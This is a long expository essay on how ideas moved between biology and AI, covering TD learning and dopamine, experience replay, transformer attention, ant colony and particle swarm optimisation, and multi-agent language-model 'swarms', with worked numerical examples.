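
Suppose a monkey sees a light and, after a short pause, gets a juice reward of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 1 and the fraction is one half. All predictions start at zero, and the prediction before the light stays at zero because the light comes at unpredictable times.

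| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when juice is due | V(light) afterwards | V(pause) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next trial, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

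In the second trial, the error at the start of the pause is V(pause) − V(light), or 0.5 − 0, so the light's value rises by half of that, to 0.25. The juice never directly follows the light, so the light gains its value from the pause, which gained it from the juice. One cue can pass value to an earlier cue in the same way.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer, had used this trick long before. His 1959 checkers program adjusted its score for each board position to match the score of a later one, and Sutton calls it the earliest and best-known use of a TD method. In 1989 Barto, Sutton and Watkins also mentioned an adaptive controller that Ian Witten had developed in 1977. Barto says the connection to Samuel "was not fully appreciated at first", and that he was surprised to learn his student had improved on a central part of such a famous program.

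Stanford HAI says that experiments on conditioning inspired TD learning. Gershman accepts this only in a weak sense. Sutton and Barto's major 1981 paper on conditioning and their 1990 chapter were based on largely the same experiments, but according to Gershman only the chapter used the TD algorithm. If those experiments had led them to the algorithm, they should have found it in 1981. Instead they found it by working out what problem a learning machine has to solve.

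The argument is a good one, but Sutton's 1988 paper complicates it by listing the 1981 conditioning model among existing TD methods. That model already learned from changes in its own output from moment to moment, though it lacked the separate terms for reward and discounted prediction. By Sutton's classification, he and Barto published the central idea as psychology before they had the general theory. TD learning borrowed from the study of animal behaviour, not from measurements of the brain, and the borrowing was fairly loose because the mathematics and proofs came from engineering.

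### Dopamine neurons and the error signal

While Sutton and Barto worked on algorithms, Wolfram Schultz was recording from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate at the time the juice was due, more than a second after the light. The last two rows of the table show the same pattern.

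Schultz published these recordings in a series of papers from 1986 onwards, and theorists soon noticed that they resembled the error signal in models of reward learning. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and two colleagues published a conference abstract on the subject in 1992, and Montague et al. (1996) applied the theory to Schultz's data in detail. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Montague recalls that the 1996 study was rejected seven times before it appeared. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) is the best-known statement of the idea. They simulated trials with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60, and the model's error moved from the reward to the first cue as it learned. They also predicted that if an experimenter left out the second cue after training, the neurons would go quiet at the moment it usually appeared.

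Sutton's general theory was already four years old when that abstract appeared, so the resemblance was recognized after the theory was developed. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. A causal test that builds on Kamin's work also supports it. In rats that had already learned about one cue, researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons when the reward came. The rats then learned about a second cue that they would otherwise have ignored, as expected if dopamine supplies the surprise that a predicted reward lacks.

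Researchers also developed distributional learning in AI before looking for it in the brain. Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published a method that predicts how likely each possible reward is, and it did better at Atari games. Dabney and colleagues then looked for evidence of distributional learning in recordings of dopamine neurons from mice given water rewards of seven different sizes. They reported in *Nature* in 2020 that the neurons differed in which rewards they signalled as better than expected.

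A group of neurons can represent a range of outcomes if some learn more from good surprises and others learn more from bad ones. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A cell that learns equally from both kinds of surprise settles on a prediction of 5. A cell that learns four times as fast from good surprises settles on 8, where a good surprise of 2, weighted by 4, balances a bad surprise of 8, weighted by 1. A cell with the opposite bias settles on 2. If a reward of 5 then arrives, the cell that predicts 8 signals that the reward was worse than expected, and the cell that predicts 2 signals that it was better. Dabney's group found that cells varied in this way, and that a cell's bias towards good or bad surprises matched the reward size at which its response changed sign.

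This is a clear case of an idea passing from AI to neuroscience. As evidence that the algorithm is "on the right track", in Gershman's sense, it is a little weaker than it looks, because two of the method's inventors were among the people who looked for it in the brain and found it.

### Is it a prediction error at all?

Some neuroscientists now doubt the 1997 interpretation, partly because dopamine neurons vary much more than early accounts suggested. Even in Schultz's recordings, only 55 to 80% of them responded in the standard way. Dudhabhate and Costa describe later work showing that cells projecting to different regions have different activity, some of which doesn't resemble a prediction error. In 2013 researchers also found that dopamine release in rats rises steadily as the animals approach a reward they fully expect. The simple theory can't explain this, because a fully expected reward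 should produce no error on the way. Defenders reply that the rise follows from the theory if the animal's estimate of value climbs increasingly steeply near the goal.

In the table's middle column, an error appears between the light and the juice during learning and later fades. This provides another test, because the burst should move gradually from the time of the juice to the earlier time of the light. Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues did not see this in rats in 2005, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift in mice in 2022.

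Timing is a deeper problem. To make their model work, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain keeps a separate signal for every moment since the light came on, each with its own weight. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do that. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) argues that a fixed set of such signals for every possible stimulus could not scale up. It proposes instead that the brain learns its representation of time along with the reward.

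The most direct challenge comes from a rival model called ANCCR, in which the animal's brain works backward from a reward to what came before it. A TD learner works forward from a cue to what it predicts. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), dopamine in ANCCR signals that a cue may have caused the reward, and memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

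*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) supports ANCCR with experiments on mice. In most TD models, more pairings of cue and reward in an hour mean more learning. The amount the mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. By that rule, a mouse that gets six rewards in an hour learns as much as one that gets 60, because it learns ten times as much from each reward.

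Supporters of prediction errors can point to an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who gave animals extra rewards that did not follow the cue they had learned. These rewards weakened the animals' response to that cue, but much less when a different cue came before them. A forward-looking learner should behave this way because it can attribute the cued rewards to the other cue, whereas a backward-looking learner's response should weaken in both cases because the rewards arrived without the original cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as the same. If so, rewards that followed the second cue still counted as following the original one, and the old association survived.

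That reply may be right, but it makes the two theories harder to tell apart, and the question is still open. The answer affects how much encouragement an engineer should take from the match between TD learning and dopamine, but not who invented TD learning, which works in machines whatever dopamine does. If ANCCR is correct, neuroscientists misread dopamine signals as TD learning for almost thirty years, partly because they already had the formula.

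### Experience replay

Using each experience once and then discarding it is wasteful. Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, proposed storing experiences and presenting them to the learning algorithm again. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) already uses the name "experience replay". *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gives a fuller account, with practical reasons for the method: some experiences are rare, and others, such as a robot's collisions, are costly to repeat.

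Lin tested the method in a simulated world with food, obstacles and moving enemies. Replay made the agents learn much faster, although their final performance was not significantly better in the easier of the two studies. He also gave two warnings that still apply. Old experiences mislead the learner if the rules of the world have changed, and replaying a lucky escape too often teaches the learner that a dangerous action is safe.

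His agents replayed each episode backwards, so that value estimates spread in fewer passes. In a corridor with places A, B and C, and food worth 1 after C, suppose that γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and each update makes the full correction. The first forward pass changes only C, because the value of the next place is still 0 when the learner updates A and B. A backward pass sets C to 1, then B to 0.9, then A to 0.81. Forward replay needs three passes to reach the same values.

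Meanwhile, neuroscientists were finding something similar in the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories. It contains place cells, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular spot. In 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson reported that place cells that had been active while a rat was awake fired more during its next sleep. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton showed in 1994 that cells that had fired together on a track tended to fire together again in sleep. Researchers later recorded the cells repeating whole routes in order, at high speed. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that rats pausing after a run replay it in reverse, and noted that this would be useful in reinforcement learning models.

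Replay was a parallel discovery, and neither field has a clear claim to be first. The first of these recordings came two years before Lin's first paper on replay, so he could have borrowed the idea, but his reference list contains no work on the hippocampus and the influences he names are computer scientists. He thanks Sutton for discussions and compares replay at length with Sutton's Dyna, a system that practises on imagined experience. Lin also chose to replay experiences backwards, because this spreads credit faster, fourteen years before Foster and Wilson saw backward replay in rats.

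In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It stored its last million frames and trained on small random samples of them, a method called replay. Replay was essential. In the game Breakout, DQN scored about 317 points with it and about 10 without. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, present DQN's use of replay as a success for neuroscience. They write that rats seem to reimagine their past movements while resting, that this principle was a key part of DQN, and that disrupting replay makes animals perform worse.

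DeepMind's first paper on DQN, in 2013, cited only Lin's dissertation for experience replay. The 2015 *Nature* paper calls replay "biologically inspired" and cites two works on memory in the brain as well as Lin. Its new authors included Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both done research on the hippocampus. The simplest reading is that the engineers took the method from Lin and the biological account came later. But Hassabis had founded the company with neuroscience in mind, and he and his colleagues may have talked about the hippocampus long before they cited research on it.

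DQN's form of replay is also less like the brain's than Lin's was. A rat's hippocampus replays a route in sequence, forwards or backwards, while DQN shuffles its memories so that consecutive training examples are mostly unrelated. The shuffling does match a theory of why the brain replays memories. James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the hippocampus mixes old memories with new ones to stop new learning from erasing the old. They got that idea partly from neural networks, which forget much of what they have learned when they are trained on one task after another. The *Nature* paper cites their work, so if the hippocampus did influence DQN, part of that influence began as a problem in machine learning.

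### Attention in the transformer

The attention used in today's language models began as a fix for a problem in machine translation. In 2014, translation networks read a sentence word by word, compressed it into one list of numbers, and produced the translation from that list, which was too small to hold a long sentence. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the network access to the whole original sentence each time it chose a new word, so that it could draw mostly on the relevant part. This raised the score for English-to-French translation on the standard quality measure from 17.8 to 26.8.

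Their paper mostly uses the terms searching and aligning, which were familiar from earlier translation software, and it cites work on computing. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made public in 2024, Bahdanau recalled thinking of translation exercises at school, in which the eyes go back and forth between two texts. He also said that Bengio chose the word "attention" in one of the last drafts. So the idea came partly from Bahdanau's memory of how people translate, and apparently not from research on attention.

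Another line of AI work has a stronger claim to a biological origin. Several programs from about 2010 onwards processed images through a small movable window, and their designers compared this with how people move their eyes around a scene. Stanford HAI's statement that the human attentional system inspired attention in neural networks fits these programs well, but the transformer comes mainly from the translation work.

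In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the word-by-word reading and kept the attention. They wanted more speed, and a network that handles all the words at once can use many processors. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the values. In "the cat drank the milk because it was thirsty", the query from "it" might score 2 with "cat" and 0 with "milk". If we ignore the other words, the weights are e² and e⁰ divided by their sum, or about 0.88 and 0.12. The new representation of "it" is then 88% the value of "cat" and 12% the value of "milk".

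Links to the brain followed within a few years. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this calculation is identical to one step of recall in a modern Hopfield network. The stored memories serve as the keys, the damaged pattern that prompts recall serves as the query, and the network returns a weighted mix dominated by the closest match. The equivalence is exact, but it does not hold for Hopfield's 1982 network. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield changed the energy function in 2016 so that the network could store many more patterns, and Ramsauer's group changed it again, three years after the transformer, to allow values between +1 and −1.

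In 2021, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens related transformers to the hippocampus. A transformer needs to mark each word's position in the text. They replaced the usual markers with ones that the network updates as it moves through a space. After training, some of its units resembled place cells and others grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. They also showed that the modified transformer is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus. The result suggests that the hippocampus could do something like attention, although ordinary language models lack the modification that produced the resemblance.

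The evidence suggests that engineers developed transformer attention first and that people recognized its parallel with biology later. Hu and colleagues' claim of a conceptual lineage from biology holds only in a weak sense. Bengio knew what psychologists meant by "attention", and the word may have shaped how people later used and extended the method, though reference lists can't confirm or rule out that influence.

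### What the dates leave open

Dates can rule out a borrowing, as they do for dopamine and TD learning, but they can't prove that one happened or show what would have happened without it. Samuel's program suggests that engineers could arrive at temporal differences without studying animals. But although the program was famous, almost thirty years passed before anyone explained why its method worked, and the people who explained it had come to the problem through conditioning and a physiologist's theory of pleasure-seeking neurons.

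It is also hard to say which field had an idea first because some of the researchers had trained or worked in both. Lin's paper on replay appeared in volume 8 of *Machine Learning* in 1992. The same volume contains a mathematical proof about TD learning by Peter Dayan, who was also publishing on dopamine neurons that year. Sutton's first degree was in psychology, and Hassabis's doctorate was in neuroscience. The references in such researchers' papers are a better guide to which journal they were writing for than to where their ideas came from.

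## Swarm intelligence: from ants and flocks to algorithms

The idea of the ant trail moved from biology into computing faster than any idea about neurons did, and the people involved left better records. Biologists in Brussels published experiments on ant colonies in 1989 and 1990, along with a formula for how ants choose between two paths. By 1991, three researchers in Milan had built an algorithm based on this work. Bird flocks inspired another well-known algorithm, although it kept little of how flocks behave. Engineers have since named algorithms after wolves, bats, fireflies and cuckoos. The people now asking them to stop include one of the inventors of the ant algorithm.

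### The double bridge

Argentine ants deposit pheromone, a scent chemical, as they walk, and they tend to follow scent that other ants have left. The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who studied termites, used the name stigmergy for this kind of communication, in which an insect changes its surroundings and the change prompts other insects to act.

Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues connected an ant nest to a food source with a bridge that split into two branches and rejoined. When the branches were equally long, the ants used both at first. Then a few more ants happened to take one branch, and the extra scent they left attracted more ants, which left still more scent. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016) reports that in 23 of 26 runs, more than 80% of the ants took the same branch, with one branch favoured in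 10 runs and the other in 13.

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) made one branch twice as long as the other. In 13 of 14 runs, more than 80% of the ants took the short branch. No ant has to compare lengths. Ants that happen to choose the short branch reach the food first. When they set off home, the far end of the long branch has no scent yet, because the ants on it are still walking. The early ants therefore tend to return by the short branch, marking it a second time.

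Colonies can also get stuck on a longer route. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, describe 18 runs in which the experimenters opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one. The ants kept to the long branch because it already had a strong trail, and the pheromone of this species fades too slowly for the colony to switch.

The biologists summed up the colony's choices in a formula:

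p₁ = (m₁ + k)ʰ / [(m₁ + k)ʰ + (m₂ + k)ʰ]

Here p₁ is the probability that the next ant takes branch 1, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of ants that have already used branches 1 and 2. A larger k makes ants slower to respond to a faint trail, and h sets how strongly they respond to a difference between the trails. The usual values are k = 20 and h = 2. After 10 ants on branch 1 and 5 on branch 2, p₁ is 30² / (30² + 25²), or 59%. After 100 ants on branch 1 and 50 on branch 2, it is 75%. With h = 1, it would be only 63%, and the colony would not reliably settle on one branch.

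Researchers disagree about how well the formula matches the ants. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, report a "very good fit" with these values. Von Thienen says the simulations matched the bridge experiments rather poorly, even though the biologists could choose k and h to suit the data. When von Thienen measured how ants respond to known amounts of pheromone and put those values into the formula, it no longer reproduced the experiments. This is a harder test than fitting k and h to the data, so von Thienen's verdict carries more weight.

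The trouble is that the biologists fitted the formula to whole colonies, not to single ants. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, followed ants across an open arena and estimated the scent at each spot from the number of ants that had passed. From about 600,000 tracked movements, they found that an ant's turn is proportional to

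(L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the amounts of scent to its left and right. With all the scent on one side, the average turn is about 35 degrees. With 60 units on the left and 40 on the right, the ratio is 0.2 and the turn about 7 degrees, and 600 against 400 gives the same result. This is Weber's law, which also describes how people judge loudness and brightness.

Perna and colleagues showed that even a proportional response to scent can make a colony pick one branch, because ants wobble as they walk. Over many steps the small turns towards the stronger scent add up, while the random wobbles partly cancel out, so a 60:40 difference in scent can become something like a 70:30 difference in where the ants arrive. In their simulated bridge about 70% of ants settled on one branch, which is less than in the real experiments, but the simulated ants did not follow walls as real ones do. A model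 by von Thienen that also used Weber's law did match the bridge results. So the formula is at best a rough summary of what colonies do, and it is wrong about the individual ant. The engineers in Milan took their inspiration from this formula long before anyone had checked it on single ants.

### From the bridge to ant colony optimisation

The engineers wanted to solve problems like that of the travelling salesman, who has to visit each city in a set once and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible routes. *Distributed Optimization by Ant Colonies* (Colorni, Dorigo and Maniezzo, 1991) proposed sending simulated ants from city to city, and *The Ant System* (Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni, 1996) set out the method in full.

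A simulated ant in city i goes next to city j with probability

pᵢⱼ = (τᵢⱼ)ᵅ(ηᵢⱼ)ᵝ / Σ (τᵢₗ)ᵅ(ηᵢₗ)ᵝ

where τᵢⱼ is the artificial scent on the link between the two cities and ηᵢⱼ is 1 divided by the distance. The sum runs over all the cities l that the ant has not visited yet. The exponents α and β set how much scent and distance matter. After every ant has finished its tour, the program updates the scent on each link:

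τᵢⱼ ← (1 − ρ)τᵢⱼ + Σ Q/Lₖ

A share ρ of the pheromone on a link evaporates. Each ant k that used the link then adds Q/Lₖ, where Q is a constant and Lₖ is the length of the ant's whole tour, so links in shorter tours gain more pheromone.

In a simple example, 30 ants choose between a short path of length 1 and a long path of length 2, each starting with a scent of 1. Half the scent evaporates each round, α and Q are 1, and β is 0, so the ants ignore distance and rely on scent alone, as real ants do. In the first round, 15 ants take each path. The old scent falls to 0.5 on both. The ants on the short path add 1 each, bringing its scent to 15.5, while those on the long path add ½ each, bringing its scent to 8. Each ant in the next round therefore takes the short path with probability 15.5 / 23.5, or 66%, so about 20 of the 30 ants choose it.

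| Round | Ants on the short path | Ants on the long path | Scent on the short path afterwards | Scent on the long path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 27.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 23 | 7 | 36.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 43.4 | 6.5 |

If β is 1 instead, the ants also take distance into account, and about 24 of them choose the short path after the same first round. Using distance improved the algorithm, but a real ant at a fork can't see how long the branches are.

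Dorigo and colleagues were open about such changes, writing that they had no interest in simulating ant colonies and that their ants would have some memory, would not be completely blind, and would live in a world where time moves in steps. They also tried three ways of leaving scent. In two of them, an ant marked each link while crossing it, much as real ants do. In the third, the ant finished its tour first and then marked the whole route according to its length. Researchers soon dropped the two more ant-like versions because they performed worse.

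Another departure from biology is the evaporation rate, which computer scientists had to raise "beyond biological plausibility", according to Bonabeau and colleagues. In the example above, a scent of 100 on an abandoned path would fall below 1 within seven rounds. The program can therefore drop a mediocre route, unlike the colonies on the late-opening bridge. Even so, the basic algorithm did badly on large sets of cities. Later versions let only the best ant leave scent, set upper and lower limits on the scent, and improved each tour with small changes such as swapping two cities. These additions made the algorithm competitive with other general-purpose methods.

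By 2000 a version of the algorithm was routing petrol trucks in Italian-speaking Switzerland. Another version directed messages through simulated telephone and computer networks, where simulated ants strengthened a route when they got through quickly. This version coped well with sudden surges in traffic. The method was weaker on problems generated completely at random, because it reinforces pieces that many good solutions share, and random problems may have none.

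Ant colony optimisation meets all the conditions for counting as copied from biology. The biological finding came first, the designers knew of it, and the algorithm's choice rule matches it. But nearly every later improvement has made the algorithm less like an ant colony.

### Reynolds's flocks

Craig Reynolds worked in computer graphics and wanted to animate birds. Drawing a separate path for every bird in a flock was slow, and the birds kept colliding. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, with the most important first:

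1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them.

Suppose a boid is flying north-east and has two neighbours on its left, both flying north. Matching their direction turns it towards the north, and staying close to them pulls it to the left. If one neighbour is about to hit it, avoidance takes priority and pushes it to the right. The flock has no leader and no preset path.

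Reynolds had read zoologists who described flocking as a balance between staying together and avoiding collisions. They suggested that a bird may pay attention only to itself, its two or three nearest neighbours, and the rest of the flock as a mass. He also noted that real flocks have no apparent size limit, since herring travel in schools up to 17 miles long. The size of his simulated flocks was limited because the program checked every boid against every other, so doubling the flock quadrupled the work.

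Reynolds admitted that the validity of his flocking model was hard to measure, and he relied partly on viewers recognising a flock when they saw it. The model was not a discovery about birds, and he did not present it as one. Ichiro Aoki, who studied fish, had published similar rules in 1982. In 2008, physicists in Rome who had photographed starlings in three dimensions reported that each bird responds to its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are, whereas a boid responds to flockmates within a certain distance. Both rules produce convincing flocks, so a convincing flock is poor evidence of which rule birds follow.

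### Particle swarms

In 1995 the social psychologist James Kennedy and the electrical engineer Russell Eberhart described, in *Particle Swarm Optimization*, how their attempt to simulate a flock had turned into a method for solving equations. Their first program made each bird copy the velocity of its nearest neighbour. The flock soon settled on a single, unchanging direction, so Kennedy and Eberhart added random changes that they called "craziness".

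They then asked how birds find a new feeder within hours of someone putting it out. The biologist E. O. Wilson had suggested that fish in a school can profit from one another's discoveries. Kennedy and Eberhart placed an imaginary cornfield on the screen, and let each bird remember the best spot it had found and know the best spot any bird had found. The flock homed in on the cornfield. Removing the craziness made nothing worse, and removing the velocity matching made the search slightly faster.

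That left very little of a flock. The simulated birds had been free to pass through each other from the start, and nothing drew them to the flock's centre, so the finished method contains none of Reynolds's three rules. For each particle, as they now called the birds, it reads

v ← v + 2r₁(p − x) + 2r₂(g − x)  and then  x ← x + v

where x is the particle's position, v its velocity, p the best position it has found itself, and g the best that the whole group has found. The program draws r₁ and r₂ at random between 0 and 1 each time.

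Suppose the task is to make (x − 3)² as small as possible, so the answer is 3. A particle is at 10 with a velocity of −1. Its own best position is 8, the group's best is 4, and both random numbers are 0.5. The new velocity is −1 + (8 − 10) + (4 − 10) = −9, which takes the particle to 1. It has overshot both the group's best position and the answer, but its error is now 4, compared with 25 at its own previous best, so p becomes 1. Kennedy and Eberhart thought that much of the method's success came from this overshooting, because it makes particles explore. When they removed the old velocity from the formula, the method became poor at finding the best solution overall.

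With the same random numbers, the next step would overshoot too far, carrying the particle to −5. Later versions multiply the old velocity by a number below 1 to slow the particles down. This was one of many changes made by 2007, when Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell published their survey, *Particle swarm optimization*.

One of the first uses of particle swarm optimization was training neural networks. A network that computes exclusive or, with three artificial neurons in its middle layer, has 13 weights and biases, so each setting of them is a point in a 13-dimensional space. Twenty particles searched this space and reached an acceptable error after 30.7 rounds on average, or about 600 trials of the network. Kennedy and Eberhart also trained a network to tell species of iris apart, and judged their method as effective as backpropagation. On recordings of electrical activity in the brain, a network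 trained by particles classified 92% of new examples correctly, against 89% for one trained by backpropagation. Kennedy and Eberhart called this evidence informal, and all these networks were tiny. Kennedy's follow-up paper, *The particle swarm*, again used particles to set network weights, and described the method as a simulation of how human societies process knowledge.

Particle swarm optimization therefore took little from biology. Kennedy and Eberhart got a hypothesis from Wilson's remark about fish and a starting program from flock simulations. They wrote that "the algorithm stands without metaphorical support".

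### Wolves, bats and cuckoos

The success of ant colony and particle swarm optimization encouraged imitation. Both are metaheuristics, general search methods that engineers can adapt to many problems. In the early 2000s researchers published a few new metaphor-based metaheuristics a year. After 2014 they published about two a month, including methods named after barnacles, chickens and reincarnation. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, had already called the new methods a "true tsunami" and complained that no idea seemed too far-fetched.

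The more serious complaint is that the new names hide old methods. Camacho Villalon, Stützle and Dorigo (2020) compared the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms with particle swarm optimisation, and concluded that all three repeat its ideas in new words. This is easiest to check in the bat algorithm, where each bat has a position and a velocity. The velocity changes by the distance to the best position found so far, multiplied by a random number called the bat's "frequency". This is the velocity equation above without the term for the particle's own best position. The inventor added rules about loudness and pulse rate, but the central step has nothing to do with echolocation. In the grey wolf algorithm, each wolf moves towards the three best solutions instead of one. In the firefly algorithm, each firefly moves towards every brighter one, where brightness means a better solution, and the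 attraction fades with distance.

These names make methods harder to compare, because readers must first translate "frequency" and "brightness" back into mathematics, and few do. The names also inflate counts of biologically inspired papers with work that contains almost no biology.

In an open letter of 2022, Campelo, Aranha and colleagues wrote that dozens of such methods have no clear motivation "beyond the desire of their authors to publish their papers". Dorigo, an inventor of the ant algorithm, signed it. The letter acknowledges the important role of natural inspiration in the field's history and does not reject it as such. Camacho-Villalón (2022) proposed criteria for telling good metaphors from bad ones and applied them to cuckoo search, which is named after birds that lay eggs in other birds' nests. One criterion is whether the metaphor brings any concept useful for solving the problem.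 Cuckoo search failed this one because its useful steps already existed in older evolutionary methods.

Ant colony optimisation does well by this standard. It came from observing how a colony finds a short path without any ant knowing the lengths, and it brought the idea of a shared, fading record that many weak searchers write and read. Ant research also supplied a method for grouping data. Some ants sort their brood by picking up or dropping an item according to how many similar items lie nearby, and computer scientists adapted a model of this behaviour. Biologists had not yet confirmed the model, but it described something that ants do. Particle swarm optimisation is harder to defend as biology than as an invention, since the method was new whatever its origin.

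The defence covers where a method came from, but not whether engineers still need the animal. They could call the pheromone "a table of weights" without changing the program. Dorigo and colleagues describe mathematical work that relates the algorithm to ordinary methods of statistical learning. In *Beyond metaphors* (2026), Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo went further, arguing that designing algorithms by hand from metaphors "belongs to the past" and that researchers should automate the design process.

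### Why large networks train by gradient

Particle swarms did not rival backpropagation for long. Gradient descent, which uses backpropagation, changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A network with a million weights and a swarm of 20 particles illustrate why gradient descent won. In each round, the swarm tries 20 settings of the network and gets 20 error scores. Backpropagation runs the network forwards once and backwards once, which takes roughly as much computation as three forward runs, and produces a million numbers, one for each weight. The swarm also has to store a position, a velocity and a best position for every particle, or 60 million numbers in all.

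Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution that no small step improves, while a particle in a swarm may overshoot and escape it. This seemed to give swarms an advantage, but such solutions turned out to matter much less in large neural networks than researchers had feared.

Methods without gradients can work at a large scale if they start from a good solution. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant adjusted language models with billions of weights using an evolutionary method that tried about 30 variants at a time. Gradient descent had already trained those models, and nobody trains a large language model from scratch with a swarm.

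Swarm methods are still used for problems that have no gradient to follow. Simulated ants suit routing and scheduling because the order of a delivery driver's stops can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, as a neural network's weights can. Particle swarms are useful when the only way to judge a design, such as the shape of an antenna, is to run a simulation. Even in these areas, swarm methods are seldom the best choice for a well-studied problem. Dorigo and colleagues conceded in 1996 that more specialised algorithms could beat theirs, and in 2006 other researchers found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points without simulated ants. The case for a general method is strongest when a problem has a feature that rules out the specialised ones. *Fifty years of metaheuristics* (Martí, Sevaux and Sörensen, 2025) reviews the history of the wider family. Swarm researchers also have their own conferences,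 so their work is less visible to people who train neural networks.

### Swarms of language models

"Swarm" has become popular again, now as a word for groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence. Dorigo and Birattari's definition of swarm intelligence excludes central control, which makes it a convenient way to check whether these groups are swarms in more than name.

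*Model Swarms*, presented in 2025 by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, uses the actual particle swarm algorithm. Each particle is a language model, and its position is a list of adjustable weights. The team started with ten copies of one model, each trained on a different kind of material, and scored them on as few as 200 examples of a new task. The copies then moved according to the particle swarm equation, with an extra term that pushed them away from the worst position found. The result beat 12 other ways of combining models, by up to 21%. A later paper from the same group also used particle swarms to decide which model should pass its answer to which. Both papers clearly build on Kennedy and Eberhart's 1995 algorithm, and they involve as little biology as it did.

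Other systems share only the name. OpenAI's Swarm, released in 2024 as a teaching tool, lets one agent hand a conversation to another. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced an "agent swarm" with its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. It can run up to 100 agents at once, but a coordinating model creates them and divides up the work, so it is not a swarm by that definition.

The closest match to stigmergy came from a project that did not borrow from insects. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of the company's model Claude had written a program of about 100,000 lines that translates C code into a form computers can run. No agent was in charge. Each copy claimed a task by leaving a small file in a shared folder, and the others saw the file and chose something else. The file works like a scent mark that keeps others away, such as the repellent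 pheromone Pharaoh's ants use to mark unrewarding trail branches. Programmers have used such files for decades to stop two programs from changing the same thing, so the similarity to insects arose independently.

It also had a weakness that a trail-following colony would share. When the copies reached one very large task, they all ran into the same error, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work, until Carlini found a way to give them different parts. The makers of the programming tool Cursor had worse results with agents of equal rank that coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because most were waiting their turn. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor's makers switched to a hierarchy of planners and workers.

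Some researchers have replaced the rules that guide simulated ants and birds with language models. In 2025, Melanie Schranz and colleagues rebuilt Reynolds's boids with a language model choosing each boid's movements. The flock still formed, but the simulation took about 300 times as long, since Reynolds's rules need a little arithmetic for each neighbour, while a language model performs billions of calculations to produce one word.

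## What citation counts show

Histories of single ideas can support either view of how much AI owes to biology, depending on whether the writer chooses the ant trail and the neocognitron or backpropagation. Citation counts cover thousands of papers, so nobody has to pick examples. But they include only what researchers chose to cite, and some of the largest counts measure how AI spread through neuroscience rather than biology's place in AI.

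### Traffic between the fields

A citation analysis treats every reference as a link between two papers. The analyst sorts the papers into fields and counts the links between fields. An AI paper that cites a study of the visual cortex is evidence that AI drew on neuroscience, and a citation to an image-recognition program in a visual cortex study is evidence of influence in the other direction.

Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, reported an analysis of this kind in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists take mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts.

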